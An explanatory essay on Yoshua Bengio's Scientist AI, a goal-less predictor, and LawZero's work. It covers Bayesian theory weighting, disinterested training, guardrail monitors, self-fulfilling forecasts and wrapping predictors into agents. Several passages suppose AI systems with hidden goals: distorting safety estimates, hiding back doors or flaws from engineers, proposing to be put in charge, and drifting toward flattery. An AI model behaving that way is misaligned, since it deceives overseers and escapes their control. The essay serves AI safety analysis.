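Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to build *Scientist AI*, a predictor that can understand agents without imitating them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances* (the actions open to it). Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could do little except report probabilities.

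The system has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that explain the data, stated as claims about what causes what. An *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The difference is like that between knowing the rules of Go and playing it well. The rules fit on a page of code, but good play takes a large neural network. The world model can produce simulated examples for the inference machine to learn from, so the system should need less real data.

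The world model gives each theory a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−*L*) × P(data | theory)

Here *L* is the theory's length in bits, and the second factor is how probable the theory made the data. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler theories get a head start. The inference machine then averages what the theories predict:

P(answer | question) = Σ weight × P(answer | question, theory)

where the weights add up to 1. Nobody could list every theory, so neural networks approximate both steps.

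Suppose a chemist wants to heat a flask to 200°C. Two theories fit all her earlier experiments, which stayed below 150°C, equally well. On the first, the mixture is stable and the chance of an explosion is 0.1%. On the second, it breaks down above 150°C and the chance is 90%. An ordinary neural network could settle on either theory, because both explain the data equally well. If it settled on the first, it would report a risk of 0.1%. If both theories are the same length, the average is

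0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 90% ≈ 45%

A chemist who accepts risks of up to 1% would not heat the flask.

The answer changes if the second theory takes longer to state:

| Extra length of the second theory | Its weight | Average risk of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| 5 bits | 3% | 2.8% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With 5 extra bits, the average still gives a warning that the first theory alone would not have given, but with 10, the risk falls below the chemist's limit. Caution therefore depends on the language the system writes its theories in, since a danger with a long description gets little weight. Bengio and colleagues accept that the choice of language is an important open question. Averaging also can't help if neither theory mentions the danger. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, because nobody can be sure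 of having found them all.

### Does it really have no preferences?

A weather forecaster who earned a bonus for accuracy and could seed clouds might make it rain on days he had predicted rain. A program that learns only from old weather records can't do this, because its predictions don't change the records.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make it a rule that training must never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, but training gives it no incentive to bring about any particular effect, so they call it "disinterested".

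A second rule is to record what people write as claims they made, not as facts. If a politician writes that a bridge is safe, the training data records that the politician said so, and the system estimates separately whether the bridge is safe. It can then treat ambitions, lies and pleas for survival as things to explain rather than examples to copy. People could also ask it what is true instead of what a person would probably say.

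To estimate the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway, Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

They sort all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, weighted by how likely each predictor is as a starting point. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

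They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot succeeds only if 20 dangerous actions all pass a safety check, and random errors let each one through a tenth of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 pass is 10⁻²⁰. But one mistaken belief, such as the belief that a certain class of chemical is harmless, could let all 20 through. Their safety argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes like this.

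The weakest part of the argument is the claim that *C* is small. Nobody has measured it. To predict people well, a system has to represent how they plan and deceive, and training will reward it for doing so accurately. This may also make a planner with its own aims more likely to form in the network. The 2026 paper replies that such a planner would have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way, and that training never rewards it for the resulting harm. That removes one cause of hidden goals, but a planner could still appear as a side effect of something that training does reward. Bengio and his co-authors also accept that a network may contain beliefs it can't express in words, so people couldn't find them by asking.

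### Who chooses the experiments?

The chemist would learn a lot by heating the flask. If the two theories are equally likely, the expected information gain is about 0.75 bits out of a possible 1. A system that ranked experiments only by how much people would learn might therefore recommend heating it despite the explosion.

In the 2025 proposal, the system learns to rate experiments by simulating them:

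1. It proposes an experiment.
2. It picks a theory at random, according to the theories' weights.
3. It simulates a result on the assumption that this theory is true.
4. It scores the result as log₂ [P(result | theory) / P(result)].

If it picks the second theory and simulates an explosion, the score is log₂ (0.9/0.45), or 1 bit. The average over many simulations approaches 0.75 bits. One network learns to estimate this average, and another, which proposes experiments, learns to favour those with high estimates.

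A separate safety check, or *guardrail*, then estimates how likely each proposed experiment is to cause harm. It would reject heating the whole flask but could allow the chemist to heat one drop behind a shield, and she would learn just as much.

This process has a goal in the ordinary sense, because it prefers some experiments to others. It uses the same quantity as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, but that agent acts for itself and plans over its whole future. Scientist AI proposes one experiment at a time, leaves people to carry it out, and keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and his colleagues would also tell the system to assume that it can't tamper with the source of its information.

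The laboratory as a whole still seeks knowledge when the system plans the experiments and the chemist carries them out. Science already divides work this way, and the chemist can refuse. But she is the slowest part of the process. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes "AI Scientists" that work with automated laboratories to form hypotheses, design and run experiments, interpret the results and start again. ARIA, the British research agency where Rowstron and Chadha work, has begun to experiment with AI in science. A laboratory that lets its system run experiments this way has built an agent, whatever the system was trained to do.

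### Predictions that come true because someone made them

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world through its answers. Suppose it predicts that a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month. Customers leave their money in the bank, and the chance really is 5%. If it had predicted 80%, customers would have rushed to withdraw their savings, and the chance would have been 80%. Either forecast would be accurate, so requiring only accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives, even though its forecast may determine whether the bank survives.

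One solution in the 2025 paper is to ask the system what would happen if someone deleted its answer before anyone read it. That question has a single answer, and the system gains no influence by answering it. But the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it, so it may be wrong if people act on it.

The 2026 version examines the effects of publishing each possible forecast. Ordinary code outside the predictor, called the *scaffold*, selects from the forecasts that would be accurate once published. Its designers must write down the selection criteria in advance so that others can inspect them. For the bank, the criterion might be to publish the accurate forecast that does the least damage.

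*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the problem of several consistent answers from the predictor to the scaffold. Somebody still has to prefer one future to another, but people can read and dispute a rule in the scaffold much more easily than a preference spread across billions of weights.

The same paper suggests giving a guardrail a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. If the risk of harm is between 0.2% and 3% and the limit is 1%, the guardrail would use the 3% and might withhold the answer or refer the decision to someone else.

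Questions with impossible premises give the system a different kind of freedom. The probability of an answer given a premise is the chance that both are true divided by the chance that the premise is true. If the premise is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and every answer is equally acceptable. A hidden agent could use that freedom to push people towards whatever it wanted, so the guardrail should refuse questions whose premises are impossible or nearly so.

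### Turning answers into actions

A person can turn Scientist AI into an agent with a few lines of code. The code repeatedly queries the predictor for what someone with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next query. As with Drexler's services, the combined system then pursues the goal, even though the predictor has none. *Tools want to become agents*, a blog post, adds that the tool might propose this itself. If someone asks it for the best plan to make money with the resources available, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge, because it is one of those resources and very capable.

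As their main defence, Bengio and his colleagues propose having another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers and block any that seem too dangerous. This would help against a careless user of a system that somebody else runs, but would do little against a thief who had copied the system and could delete the check. They accept that technical measures can't solve this problem alone, and also call for security, laws and international treaties.

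People may also approve a plan because they can't understand it. If Scientist AI designs a chip with billions of parts, no engineer can check every one. Gwern mentions researcher Stuart Armstrong's concern that a summary might leave out the one drawback people would care about. Scientist AI is meant to give a probability for each step of its reasoning and let people question the steps in as much detail as they like. That helps, but if an argument has 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole argument has only a 61% chance of being right.

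A disinterested predictor still has an advantage over an agent when engineers check its designs. An agent may have hidden a flaw from them. With the predictor, they would be looking for mistakes, not concealed flaws, and they could ask it where mistakes were most likely. This advantage disappears if the predictor has hidden goals.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends using the predictor alongside independent checks and controls on what a system can do. If an agent proposes a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms before anyone installed it. The forecasts don't have to be perfect, since other safeguards might catch what the predictor missed.

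### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial funding at $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts it at $30 million. Even the larger figure is about a thousandth of the most OpenAI could raise in its March 2025 funding round.

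LawZero's main published result is the mathematical safety argument, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Developers can use the argument to decide what to build and which assumptions to test, but it does not include a test of a trained system. For instance, it sets out requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data but gives no finished method. In late July, LawZero (2026) said NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

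Researchers have tested some of the ingredients, including the *generative flow network*, a method for training a neural network to produce many good candidates, each with a frequency proportional to how good it is. It suits the world model because it is designed to find all the plausible theories, while ordinary training might settle on one. Experiments have used such networks to generate causal theories, but in 2025 Bengio and his co-authors noted that each theory covered a single domain and was short enough for a small network to produce. Researchers have not yet shown whether the method can handle theories about the whole world.

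LawZero's more immediate plan is to adapt existing language models into guardrails for other companies' agents. This partly answers Gwern's economic argument, because companies wouldn't have to give up agents. But Bengio told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by TRT World, that a guardrail has to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. Someone would therefore have to train a predictor at the scale of the leading agents. Bengio hopes a smaller demonstration will persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for the full-scale version.

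So far, AI companies have kept building agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says they do so because customers want agents, and argues that systems become more driven as developers train them to solve harder problems. In Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favour agents because of pressure for quick profits and lower costs. His 2025 paper suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents. That seems likely for medicine and basic science, but much less so for military uses and automated office work, where buyers want systems that act.

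### Could it build its own successor?

Bengio and his colleagues want Scientist AI to help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. As a predictor with no goals, it would have no reason to hide a back door in the code, whereas an agent asked for the same help might do so to serve its own goals.

Scientist AI could also help to improve itself by predicting which changes to its training would make the next version more accurate. People would choose a change, train the new version and test it. Repeated over several versions, this could become recursive self-improvement. Karnofsky suggested a similar process for a tool, which would be to run it through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, or until it reached a set level of intelligence, and then stop with a new tool.

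The successor will be disinterested only if its developers follow the same rules again. A company could easily break them without noticing. Suppose it trains ten predictors, releases them all and bases the next generation on the one that customers like best. If customers prefer flattery, the company will be selecting for answers that please people, even though no training run rewarded them. Choosing predictors this way is an ordinary business practice, but the 2026 paper's rules forbid using the effects of released answers to select future predictors.

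The outcome also depends on what people ask for. If they ask for the most accurate predictor, they may get another predictor, but the honest answer to a request for the most useful successor may be an agent. The guardrail would then have to forecast the behaviour of a system more capable than itself, the same difficulty Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's machines had in trusting their successors.

Unlike Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, Scientist AI would have no goals to protect, so its developers could correct it without resistance. For the same reason, it wouldn't try to stop them from turning it into an agent.
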